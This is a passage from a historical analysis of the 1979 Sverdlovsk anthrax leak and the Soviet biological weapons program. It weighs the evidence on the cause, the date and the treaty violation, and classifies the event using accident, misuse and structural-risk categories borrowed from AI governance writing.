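# The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax release and the Soviet Biopreparat program: accident, misuse and structural risk in one case

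## Background: the release, the weapons program and three categories of risk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a Soviet military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants and lies about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The site was in the southern part of the city, with an army base, a residential neighborhood and a ceramics factory downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Compound 19 was part of a secret biological weapons program that the Soviet Union ran in breach of a treaty it had signed. One can attribute the deaths to an accident, to the deliberate misuse of biology, or to the military rivalry that kept the program going, and each explanation suggests a different way of preventing such deaths.

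The figure of 66 deaths comes from Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the report of a team of American and Russian researchers. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers started from a list of 68 names that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved autopsy specimens did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man from the pathologists' notes. They also traced 11 survivors. Some accounts still use 68, and the first rumors to reach the West were of a thousand or more deaths.

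### Anthrax

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, lives in soil and forms spores, dormant cells that can survive for many years and become active again inside a body. The *Clinical Overview of Anthrax* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) classifies the illness by how the spores enter the body. Spores that enter through a cut cause a skin infection, which kills up to 20% of untreated patients and almost none of those who receive the right antibiotics. Eating raw or undercooked meat from an infected animal can cause the gastrointestinal form, which kills more than half of untreated patients. Inhalation anthrax, the deadliest form, is almost always fatal without treatment, and about 55% of patients survive with aggressive treatment.

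The Sverdlovsk dispute came to center on the route of infection, which would show whether the source was contaminated meat from a farm or market or spores released into the air. The meat explanation had some plausibility because livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution. Inhalation anthrax usually develops within a week of exposure but can take up to two months, and people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for nearly six weeks. American intelligence analysts at first thought that such a long run of deaths required two causes, an airborne release followed by contaminated meat, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents.

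Anthrax is not contagious, and Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that any patient in Sverdlovsk had infected another. The release harmed only the people and animals that the spores reached. Soviet weapons scientists also studied plague, which could have spread from person to person if it had escaped.

### What the treaty forbids

The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, four years before the release. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons but left states free to develop and store them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in its overview *Biological Weapons Convention*, summarizes Article I of the BWC as an undertaking never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article II obliges members to destroy any they have or divert them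 to peaceful purposes.

Biological weapons are hard to define because vaccine makers and hospital laboratories also need dangerous microbes. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that no protective, medical or other peaceful purpose can justify, along with the weapons and equipment for delivering them. It does not list forbidden organisms. The International Committee of the Red Cross stresses in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the ban on agents and toxins is therefore not absolute. A laboratory may lawfully keep some anthrax to test a vaccine, but the state breaches the convention if the amount is more than vaccine testing can explain.

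The treaty allowed defensive research, and officials at Compound 19 later relied on this in their account. They said that in 1979 they had been developing an improved anthrax vaccine and knew of no escape. Some Western scientists also thought that a leak, if there had been one, might have come from defensive research. Proof that spores had escaped from a military laboratory would therefore not have been enough to prove a violation. That would also have required knowing what the laboratory was doing with the spores and how many it had.

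The BWC created no inspectorate or routine visits to check whether members were complying. A member that suspects another of a violation can request consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union held a veto in the Council. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group of member states that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

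The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositary states, with the United States and the United Kingdom. Depositaries keep the official texts and receive the documents by which other countries join. The role is clerical and includes no enforcement power, but it made the Soviet government a public custodian of the treaty while its own laboratories were violating it. Russia holds the role today.

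### Compound 19 and Biopreparat

Compound 19 was never part of Biopreparat, though many retellings conflate the two. Compound 19 was a Ministry of Defence site, a closed military settlement with laboratories and apartment houses for about 5,000 people. Biopreparat, founded in April 1974, was a nominally civilian organization that hid a large part of the weapons work behind ordinary pharmaceutical and microbiological business. The term "the Soviet program" covers both the military sites and Biopreparat.

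The fullest account of how the program's civilian and military parts fitted together is Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), a study for the US National Defense University. It describes Biopreparat as the civilian component of a program in which the Communist Party leadership and the military's General Staff made the main decisions. In a separate article, Zilinskas called the Ministry of Defence's share larger and more important, and added that outsiders knew almost nothing about it.

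Most of what people outside Russia know about the Soviet biological weapons program comes from former Biopreparat employees, several of them defectors. Even the managers among them lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, and they had often learned what they knew of the military side from officers they worked with. The government documents are still classified, and the officers and officials who ran the program have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it had an offensive purpose. The evidence about Compound 19, a military facility, is therefore much thinner than the large literature on Biopreparat might suggest, and what a defector knew about a Biopreparat institute may not hold for a military one.

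### Timeline

- **25 November 1969.** President Richard Nixon ends the American offensive biological weapons program.
- **1971.** A top-secret Soviet edict gives high priority to modern biotechnology for military purposes and orders the creation of Biopreparat, according to Zilinskas.
- **10 April 1972.** The BWC opens for signature. The Soviet Union signs it the same month.
- **April 1974.** The Soviet government founds Biopreparat.
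- **26 March 1975.** The BWC enters into force.
- **2 April 1979.** Anthrax spores escape from Compound 19. Meselson and colleagues inferred the day from wind records and from the victims' movements that week.
- **October 1979 to March 1980.** A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt prints the first reports of a germ accident. As the story spreads, Washington accuses Moscow of breaking the treaty, and the Soviet news agency TASS answers that the outbreak was a natural one.
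- **April 1988.** Soviet scientists present the tainted-meat explanation, with autopsy data, at meetings in the United States.
- **1989.** Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defects to Britain. Zilinskas puts this in March; other accounts say October.
- **February to May 1992.** Boris Yeltsin, now Russia's president and in 1979 the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region, tells President George Bush in private that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological warfare installation. In May he blames the military in public.
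- **June 1992 to November 1994.** Meselson's team visits the city twice, then publishes its finding that an airborne escape from the military site caused the outbreak.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The categories of accident, misuse and structural risk come from work on artificial intelligence. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, then both at the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, observed that analysts tended to divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and argued that this left out structural risk. Their definitions also apply to other technologies once they are widened to cover failures of organizations as well as machines.

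Accident risk, on this reading, is the risk of harm from a technology or organization behaving in ways nobody intended, for example when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using a technology for unethical, usually malicious, purposes, such as fabricating a realistic video to disrupt an election.

Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition surrounding the people involved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A risk is structural if changing any single actor's behavior would leave the danger about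 the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Influence can also run the other way, with competition affecting how people handle a technology. In early 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking, partly because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

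The choice of category matters because each suggests a different remedy. Accidents call for more careful engineers and better equipment. Misuse calls for keeping the technology from people with bad intentions or changing their incentives. Structural risk calls for binding several actors at once, through a treaty or a regulator, because improving one actor does little.

The Sverdlovsk release seems to fit the definitions of accident, misuse and structural risk. It counts as an accident because there is no good evidence that anyone at Compound 19 meant to expose the city. Wampler and Blanton, relying on later information from people involved in the program, attribute the escape to maintenance staff who failed to replace a filter. The release also looks like misuse by a state, because the filter served a plant that produced anthrax for a program the Soviet Union had promised not to have. The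 risk was structural as well, because the program had grown out of superpower rivalry. Zilinskas describes a General Staff that believed it was behind the United States, and weapons scientists who had to attend KGB briefings where they were told that the Americans were secretly continuing the work Nixon had ended.

None of these categories fits the case perfectly. Nobody used a weapon against Sverdlovsk, so any malice lay in the program rather than the escape. The structural reading is harder to sustain because the United States had publicly renounced biological weapons ten years earlier. Zilinskas's own account of the program's expansion also complicates it, since two men, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov, did most of the persuading. If the program would have stayed small without them, then under the single-actor test the case is less structural than the Cold War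 setting would suggest.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey of such incidents, lists Sverdlovsk under accidental releases, in a subclass for accidents in state bioweapon programs, and describes the research in those programs as illegal. The main heading covers the accident and the subclass covers the violation, but the classification leaves out the Cold War rivalry. Assigning each harmful event to exactly one category can be called single-category sorting, and an event that meets two or more of the definitions at once can be called a straddling case. Whether Sverdlovsk is a straddling case depends partly on whether the event is defined as a few hours on a Monday in April 1979 or as the years of weapons work that had put the spores in the building.

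## The accident: what escaped, and in what sense nobody meant it to

Considered on its own, the release, which lasted a few hours on a Monday in April 1979, looks like an industrial accident. There is strong evidence of where and when the spores escaped but much weaker evidence of why, and what sort of accident this was depends on the cause. Outside scientists had to investigate thirteen years later, without the hospital files or access to the inside of Compound 19.

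### Tracing the dead

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the American and Russian team, reached the city in June 1992. The key document his team obtained was the government's list of 68 dead, with names, birth years and home addresses. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled that the list came to light when the KGB sent the names to Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament. She had written to Yeltsin that her constituents would be entitled to larger pensions if government activity had caused the epidemic.

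Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, took the list from door to door. By Meselson's account, all but one household let her in. She asked where the dead had worked, or whether they had been pensioners who stayed at home. Meselson and colleagues gathered interviews about 43 people on the list and nine survivors. They read the markers in the part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims, where 61 names matched the list. They also obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, hospital lists of about 110 patients apparently screened for anthrax, and the full case histories of five survivors.

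These sources can be checked against one another. The hospital lists recorded 48 deaths, and 46 of those people were on the government's list. That list also included 41 of the 42 people autopsied, all but the unidentified man whom the team added to its count. If officials had left many victims off the list, the hospital and autopsy records should have included more people who were missing from it.

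The list is most likely to be incomplete for Compound 19 itself. It includes five people who had lived there, but the team did no interviews inside. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, heard from a scientist who had worked at the site that 105 people had died (Alibek and Handelman, *Biohazard*, 1999). No list of names supports that number, but it could be right, so 66 is best read as a minimum.

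### The map, the animals and the wind

The team's map also shows 66 patients, the ones for whom the team knew both a home and a workplace. Some of them survived, so this is not the same group as the 66 dead.

The researchers mapped each patient where he or she had probably spent the daytime hours in the week of 2 April. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers, vacationers and the unemployed at their homes. Of the 66 patients, 57 fell in a narrow strip, about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Counting those three at their home addresses favors the hypothesis a little, but the pattern hardly depends on them. Of the remaining six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker might have entered the strip for their jobs, and a fourth was working temporarily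 in the same district.

Five army reservists made it possible to date the release. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, and at first seemed not to fit the pattern of cases. Their families said all five had attended reserve classes at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19. One family's diary showed that the classes began at 08:30 on Monday 2 April. The men went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day, and no earlier than that Monday. The first patient whose onset the team could date fell ill on 4 April, which leaves a window of about two days for the release.

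Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, all on the continuation of the strip. The farthest, Abramovo, is 50 kilometers from Compound 19. Seven sheep and a cow, each with a different owner, died there between 5 and 10 April, and villagers told the team that no person there had caught the disease. Meselson had nearly seen this pattern twelve years earlier, in 1980, when he noticed that four of the villages named in a Soviet veterinary article stood in a straight line, but he supposed that a highway might explain it.

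The animal records include one unexplained event, the forced slaughter of a sheep in the village of Rudniy on 28 March, five days before the release. The team found no documented diagnosis of anthrax for that animal. The disease was already established in the region's livestock, so a single earlier case would not change the overall pattern much, but defenders of a natural outbreak can fairly cite it.

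The team found weather readings from the city's Koltsovo airport in an archive in Boulder, Colorado. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the line of human and animal cases only on 2 April, from 04:00 to 19:00. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed a wind from that direction. Several escapes could have produced that line only if the same rare wind had blown each time, so the team concluded that most or all of the infections came from an escape on 2 April.

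A single day of exposure could produce nearly six weeks of new cases because anthrax spores can stay alive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease, as experiments on other primates had shown. If everyone breathed in the spores on 2 April, the most common incubation period in the fatal cases was nine or ten days and the longest was 43. Textbooks gave too short a period, five to seven days. Meselson told Statecraft that he had taken the official tainted-meat story seriously because, on that figure, a passing cloud could not keep infecting people for weeks, whereas meat in a refrigerator could.

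Alibek instead blames the late cases on the cleanup. He believes city workers stirred up settled spores when they hosed roofs and scrubbed trees. Meselson's team thought that settled spores would have caused few if any further lung infections. The weekly counts of new fatal cases fit the team's view better, since they declined steadily after the peak, and a second round of exposure should have produced a second rise.

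The Russian newspaper *Rossiyskiye Vesti* published another objection in September 1992, that a leak from Compound 19 should have struck hardest right beside the fence. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels and thins, so it reaches more people, and the number of victims falls more slowly than one might expect. They also did not know exactly where people inside the two military compounds had been. They concluded only that the distribution of cases was not inconsistent with a source at Compound 19.

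The estimated weight of the spores that escaped ranges from a few milligrams to nearly a gram because it is uncertain how susceptible people are. Such a small amount alone is not enough to determine whether the work at the site broke the treaty.

### The bodies and the bacterium

The map shows where people were when they became infected. Investigators needed the autopsies to learn how the bacteria had entered the body. Soviet physicians visiting the United States in 1988 had reported 64 deaths among 96 cases, a toll very close to the later one, but had attributed every death to intestinal anthrax.

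*Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) describes 42 victims whose tissue and notes the local pathologists had kept. All had hemorrhages in the lymph nodes of the chest, which drain the lungs. Only nine had inflamed nodes in the abdomen, where infection from swallowed spores would be expected to show. Yet 39 had bleeding lesions in the walls of the stomach or intestines, and 21 had bleeding in the membranes around the brain. The pathologists attributed these injuries to bacteria that had spread through the bloodstream from the original site of infection. The intestinal damage was real, and it probably helped Soviet physicians make their diagnosis of intestinal anthrax look plausible abroad.

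Two of the survivors whom Meselson's team interviewed reported anthrax of the skin rather than the lungs, one on the neck and one on the shoulder. These cases lend little support to the meat explanation, because the pattern of deaths and the condition of the bodies both indicate infection through the lungs.

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from the same preserved tissue, using samples from two victims. Preservatives had damaged the DNA, and only 1.2% of the sequence data matched the bacterium (most of the rest was human), but that was enough to cover about 99% of a reference anthrax genome. The researchers found no mutations linked to drug resistance, no genes that Russian scientists had inserted into other anthrax strains, and no traces of common genetic engineering tools. They concluded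 that the bacterium was consistent with a natural strain from Russia.

Jackson and colleagues had earlier reported signs of mixed strains in tissue from the outbreak. Sahl's group found no mixture in the two specimens it sequenced, but two specimens cannot represent every victim, so whether more than one strain escaped remains open. The genome does help clarify what kind of accident this was. A laboratory accident can happen because an organism has properties that its makers did not expect. Nothing in these two samples suggests that happened here. The bacterium caused the disease it normally causes, and the failure was in its containment.

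### What failed at Compound 19

Meselson's team ended their paper by saying that the activities at the compound and the cause of the release remained to be learned. Decades later, Meselson told Statecraft that he still did not know whether the familiar story about a missing filter was true. He was sure only that the spores had escaped as airborne particles, not in a liquid spill. He guessed that staff had been exposing monkeys to anthrax in experiments, whereas Alibek describes a factory making anthrax for weapons.

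Alibek and Handelman give the most detailed account of the filter story. On the last Friday of March 1979, a technician at the production plant removed a clogged exhaust filter and left his supervisor a note saying that it needed replacing. Army rules required the supervisor to record this in the logbook for the next shift, but he did not. The night manager read the logbook, saw nothing unusual and ordered the machines to start. Several hours passed before a worker noticed that the filter was missing. The supervisor then shut the machines down and had a new one installed.

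Alibek was not there. In 1979 he worked in Siberia for Biopreparat, which did not include Compound 19. That June he first heard of an accident from a visiting colonel who had been drinking vodka and refused to give details. He pieced the rest together from people who had been at the plant and from officers in charge of the cleanup. His informants were well placed, but he names hardly any of them, and he published the story twenty years after the event. The exact wording of the technician's note is the sort of detail that people tend to improve as they retell a story. His versions also differ slightly. In Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, a summary for American television that draws on an interview with him, workers realized the mistake "shortly after", rather than after several hours, as in the book.

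Some of what Alibek writes about the city is wrong. He reports that nearly everyone on the night shift of the ceramics factory was dead within a week. Meselson's team found 18 patients who worked at the factory, which had about 1,500 daytime employees, and deaths across the outbreak continued for weeks. Alibek also says that few victims were women because women seldom worked nights, but 22 of the 77 patients in the team's table were women, several of them pensioners. His book is good evidence that people inside the program believed a filter was missing, but poor evidence for the hour-by-hour sequence of events.

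A second account comes from a retired Soviet counterintelligence officer who had served in Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to a June 2021 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the Sverdlovsk journalist Alexander Pashkov tracked him down in Ukraine for a 1992 documentary. The officer said that telephone intercepts at the laboratory had revealed a technician's failure to replace a safety filter. If the intercepts exist, they are the closest thing to a record made at the time, but the public has only the officer's recollection of them, given to a journalist thirteen years later.

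The newspaper *Izvestiya* printed another version in November 1991, from a retired general. He said he had learned from the KGB that someone from the laboratory arrived early one morning and began work without turning on the safety filters. In this version the filters were in place, and the worker neglected to use them. Nobody knows when the KGB told the general this or how it had found out.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, report that Russian sources blame a defect in the air-handling system serving the production equipment. This could be a missing filter or a purely mechanical fault. Zilinskas has said that the book draws on interviews with former Biopreparat employees, autobiographies by weapons scientists and articles by Russian investigative reporters. He and Leitenberg sifted these sources more carefully than most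 writers on the subject, but the material comes largely from people who, like Alibek, were outside the military side of the program.

Later retellings are not independent evidence. Sahl and colleagues repeat a story of filters compromised during routine maintenance, attributed to "local sources" in earlier publications. Wampler and Blanton's version also comes from later testimony by people in the program. There may be only two independent sources, the KGB and the staff who talked to Alibek's informants, and the KGB may have got its information from the staff. The accounts agree, probably correctly, that spores left through an air system whose filtration was not working. They disagree about who did what, and no public document shows which account is right.

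From 1990 onward, officials at the facility told Russian reporters that they knew of no escape. They had the best access to the facts but also the strongest reasons to hide them, so their denials are weak evidence against the map. In 1992 the chairman of Yeltsin's committee overseeing biological and chemical disarmament also doubted that the infection had started at the military site, and promised an investigation. Its results had not appeared when Meselson's team published in 1994.

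A later, bolder denial blamed sabotage. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and a co-author, 2001) claimed that anthrax strains from South Africa and North America had killed nearly 50 Soviet citizens. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the idea of a deliberate release by Western agents had spread in Russia. The strain's genome fits this theory poorly. In the family tree that Sahl and colleagues built from 193 anthrax genomes, the Sverdlovsk strain sits beside two Asian vaccine strains, one of them Russian, and most of its other near relatives come from Eastern Europe. A saboteur could in principle have used a local strain, but Petrov and his co-authors claimed the strains were foreign.

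### Friday night or Monday morning

The accounts also differ on the date. Alibek puts the release on the night of Friday 30 March. One of the Russian sources in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history puts it in the evening or night of 2 to 3 April. Meselson's team concluded that it happened during the day on Monday 2 April.

Alibek got his date from a Sverdlovsk scientist who remembered hearing of the first death on the following Monday. He suspects the KGB altered the dates on the earliest medical reports. He also writes that Western scientists favored 3 or 4 April, although Meselson's team had published the date of 2 April five years before his book came out.

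The KGB could have falsified hospital papers, but it is much harder to see how it could have altered a reservist's diary, his family's memories and a weather archive in Colorado. The five reservists are the main evidence against Alibek's date of Friday 30 March, because they had no known reason to be near Compound 19 that night and all five died. The published wind analysis covers April, so it cannot rule out a northerly wind on 30 March. But if the release happened that Friday, the reservists would have to have caught anthrax from spores that had been on the ground for more than two days, which the team considered unlikely.

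A release on the night of Monday 2 April conflicts with the wind record. The airport reported no wind from the right direction after 19:00, and by 04:00 the next morning the air was still. The patients' whereabouts also count against a night release. The reservists had gone home by then. The case table lists another thirteen patients who worked inside the strip but lived outside it, and the team's mapping treated none of them as a night worker, so they too should have been outside it at night.

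A popular account from the University of Texas Medical Branch combines the stories. In it, the filter came off at the end of one shift and the spores escaped when production resumed the next morning, 2 April. This fits the wind but differs from Alibek's account, in which the plant ran three shifts around the clock and the machines restarted the same night. The *Izvestiya* version also has an early-morning start and agrees better with the weather than Alibek's, but its source is no stronger. The most defensible position is to accept the team's date and treat every account of what the staff did as unconfirmed.

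### What kind of accident

For the purpose of sorting risks, an event is an accident if nobody in charge intended the harm, regardless of whether they foresaw the danger, could have prevented it or deserve blame. People often treat those separate questions as part of the word's meaning.

An error is an act or omission that departs from what a person meant to do or what a procedure required. Errors cause many accidents, but most errors harm nobody, and an accident can happen even when everyone has followed the rules. In Alibek's account, the clearest error is the supervisor's failure to write in the logbook. The night manager who started the machines had checked the log, as he was supposed to. If the cause was instead an undetected defect in the air-handling system, there may have been no error that night.

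Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take, whether or not the person noticed the danger. The supervisor's omission probably qualifies, given what the filters were for. So does the design of the operation, if Alibek describes it correctly. He writes that the exhaust filters were the only barrier between the anthrax and the outside world, and that they often clogged. One tired officer's failure to make a logbook entry should not have been enough to let a plant in a city of 1.2 million people run without a filter.

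Under the American Model Penal Code of 1962, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of it. The *Izvestiya* version might suggest that a laboratory worker knew the filters were off and went ahead anyway. That would have been reckless, but nobody has established that it happened.

The commanders are a different case. Alibek describes showing a Biopreparat plant in February 1981 to General Vladimir Lebedinsky, the new head of the army directorate that ran Compound 19. Lebedinsky joked that the plant needed so much glass to contain so few germs, and said that his own installations did without it. When a senior Communist Party official replied that with such precautions Lebedinsky might have avoided what happened at Sverdlovsk, the general turned pale and said nothing.

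If Alibek remembers the exchange accurately, a senior official blamed the release on weak containment, and the army was still content with less protection than Biopreparat two years later. This is better evidence than the logbook story because Alibek was present for the exchange. It supports a charge of negligence against the organization and makes recklessness plausible, since commanders who vaccinated their workers against anthrax knew it was dangerous. It does not show what any of them knew about the filters in the spring of 1979.

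The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the idea of a "normal accident" in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The term applies only to systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and in which one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. He distinguished this from accidents in which a part fails and the consequences follow a path the designers could have predicted.

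The filter story is a predictable failure of that sort. Any engineer at the plant could have said what would happen if the machines ran with an open exhaust, and a second barrier or an automatic cutoff might have prevented it. Missed messages at a change of shift are common in factories, so the lapse was normal in the everyday sense, but not in Perrow's, which requires several faults to combine in a way nobody expected. The air-handling defect might qualify, but the published accounts give too little detail to tell.

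Whether a disaster caused by negligence should be called an "accident" is disputed. The argument is clearest in a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to dividing the ways AI might destroy humanity into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so absolves developers who should have known better. In the discussion below his post, he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also objects to "misuse", because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He expects harm to come mostly from people who accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

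Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" does allow for blame when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. He agreed with Krueger that "accident" conveys a lack of blame outside the deployment of a technology or product. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often describes reality better. He worried that people who think in terms of accidents will conclude that developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

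Industrial usage suggests that "accident" fits Sverdlovsk, although Compound 19 was not selling a product and Shah's concession might therefore seem to support Krueger. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned a great deal of blame. A bioweapons plant with exhaust filters and three shifts is closer to a power station than to a household mishap. Krueger is right, though, that some people will hear the word as an excuse, and the Soviet government had every reason to want them to.

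Seb Farquhar offered a compromise in that discussion, reading Krueger as placing negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. This is hard to apply to Sverdlovsk, because one would have to establish negligence before classifying the event, and after more than four decades nobody can say for certain who was negligent, or how. Intention is easier to judge on the surviving evidence. It is better to let "accident" mean only that the harm was unintended, and to argue about fault separately.

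By that standard the release was an accident. Ten of the dead on the official list lived in the two military compounds, and the five reservists also died. Commanders who wanted to expose the city are unlikely to have started with their own households and soldiers. No credible source describes an order to release anything, and the only theory that involves intent, foreign sabotage, does not fit the genome. The accident was very probably negligent, though that conclusion depends on accepting at least the outline of the filter stories. Recklessness is possible but unproved, and there is no good reason to call the release a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

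The escape was an accident, but the decision to keep the spores in the building was not, and some of what followed may not have been either. Alibek reports that several senior officers learned of the missing filter that same night and that nobody alerted the city. Doctors did not confirm anthrax in the laboratory until 11 April, after patients had been dying for days. If the officers did know, any death that a prompt warning would have prevented is harder to call accidental.

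## Misuse: the treaty violation and the Biopreparat program

The spores escaped from Compound 19 by accident, but they were there because of a deliberate decision in Moscow. If that decision was a misuse of biology, the 66 deaths may also count partly as misuse. This depends on what the anthrax was for and how broadly "misuse" is defined.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse in terms of ends that are unethical and "typically" malicious, which leaves room for wrongdoing without malice. The verb "use" is less clear, because a government can use microbiology to build a weapon and then use the weapon on people. Separating possession, preparation and use helps remove this ambiguity. Possession means holding the germ or the weapon. Preparation is the work that would let an army fight with it, such as research, testing, factories and war plans. Use means releasing it on purpose to do harm.

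The Geneva Protocol dealt only with the use of biological weapons. The BWC bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, so a state can violate it without hurting anyone. Article I does not mention use, but members declared at a 1996 review conference that use would also violate the article.

### A civilian organization run by generals

On 24 April 1974 a civilian agency, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, issued the order that created Biopreparat. Biopreparat's first head, Vsevolod Ogarkov, was a major general in the reserves. A reserve colonel briefly succeeded him, followed by Yuri Kalinin, a lieutenant general who stayed until 2001. Biopreparat reported, according to Zilinskas, to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which also ran the military side of the program.

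The 1974 order carried out decisions that the leadership had already taken. Zilinskas dates the secret founding edict to 1971. He also quotes the director of a Moscow institute that took part, who told an interviewer of three joint decrees by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The dates may refer to different documents, but nobody can check while the decrees remain classified. The director was not trying to expose the program, since he called the work "biosecurity" and praised the man who had argued for it. But he confirmed that the orders came from the top of the state, that they involved five institutes of the Academy of Sciences and several ministries, and that "strong material and financial support" came with them. The public record contains little more about funding. Biopreparat did not rely on selling medicines, but outsiders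 cannot tell how much it cost while the archives are closed.

Biopreparat inherited some of its facilities and staff. In the late 1950s the Soviet government had begun building factories that made ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and could switch to weapons agents in wartime. One was at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, and another was near Omutninsk, northeast of Kirov. A military technical bureau kept their wartime sections ready. In June 1974 Biopreparat took over both factories and most of the bureau's key staff. The standby plants were clearly a form of preparation, since they let the state keep the capacity to make weapons instead of a large stock of them, while a visitor would have seen a working civilian factory.

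The research centers were newer. The main ones were in Leningrad, at Obolensk near Moscow (bacteria), at Koltsovo in Siberia (viruses), and at Lyubuchany (immunity). Another complex, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, combined development with production. Zilinskas describes their common aim as using genetic engineering to create strains better suited to military purposes than natural ones. The work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and a parallel program against livestock and crops was called Ekology. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, found that every agent the Soviet military produced and stockpiled came from the older, unmodified generation.

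The anti-plague system, a network of Soviet public health institutes responsible for protecting the country from dangerous infections, also became involved. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) traces how the system became the lead agency for defense against biological attack during the 1960s, under the name Project 5, and how its tasks then grew. An institute in this system could do legitimate work on plague while also helping the weapons program.

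Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a cover story with several layers. Neighbors and most visitors were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15% of the work was civilian. Employees who could see that there was other work were told it was defensive. Only people with a special clearance, known as F, were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Koltsovo, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

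Many of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later published his memoirs, remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand. Knowledge of the treaty also varied. Biopreparat scientists have maintained that nobody told them about the BWC, and when *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect, it did not print Article I or Article II. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty and the official claim that the Americans were violating it.

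Estimates of Biopreparat's size depend on what the writer counts. Anthony Rimmington, who published a history of the organization in 2021, puts its staff at 30,000 to 40,000 and counts at least 40 facilities in 15 cities by 1988. Richard Preston wrote in a 1998 *New Yorker* profile of Ken Alibek that Alibek had 32,000 subordinates. Leitenberg and Zilinskas name five principal centers and about 40 other sites. Alibek's higher figure of about 60,000 people covers the whole Soviet program, including the military.

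These totals include mechanics, guards and people producing real medicines, so none of them is the number of people who knowingly made weapons. If the share of F clearances at Vector was typical, which nobody has shown, only two or three hundred people in all of Biopreparat officially knew what it was for. The intentions attributed to "the Soviet state" were those of a small group in the party leadership, the General Staff and the weapons institutes.

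### A defector, a visit and a box of papers

Western governments knew little of this for fifteen years. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on the program in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The Federation of American Scientists quotes this judgment in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, its summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book.

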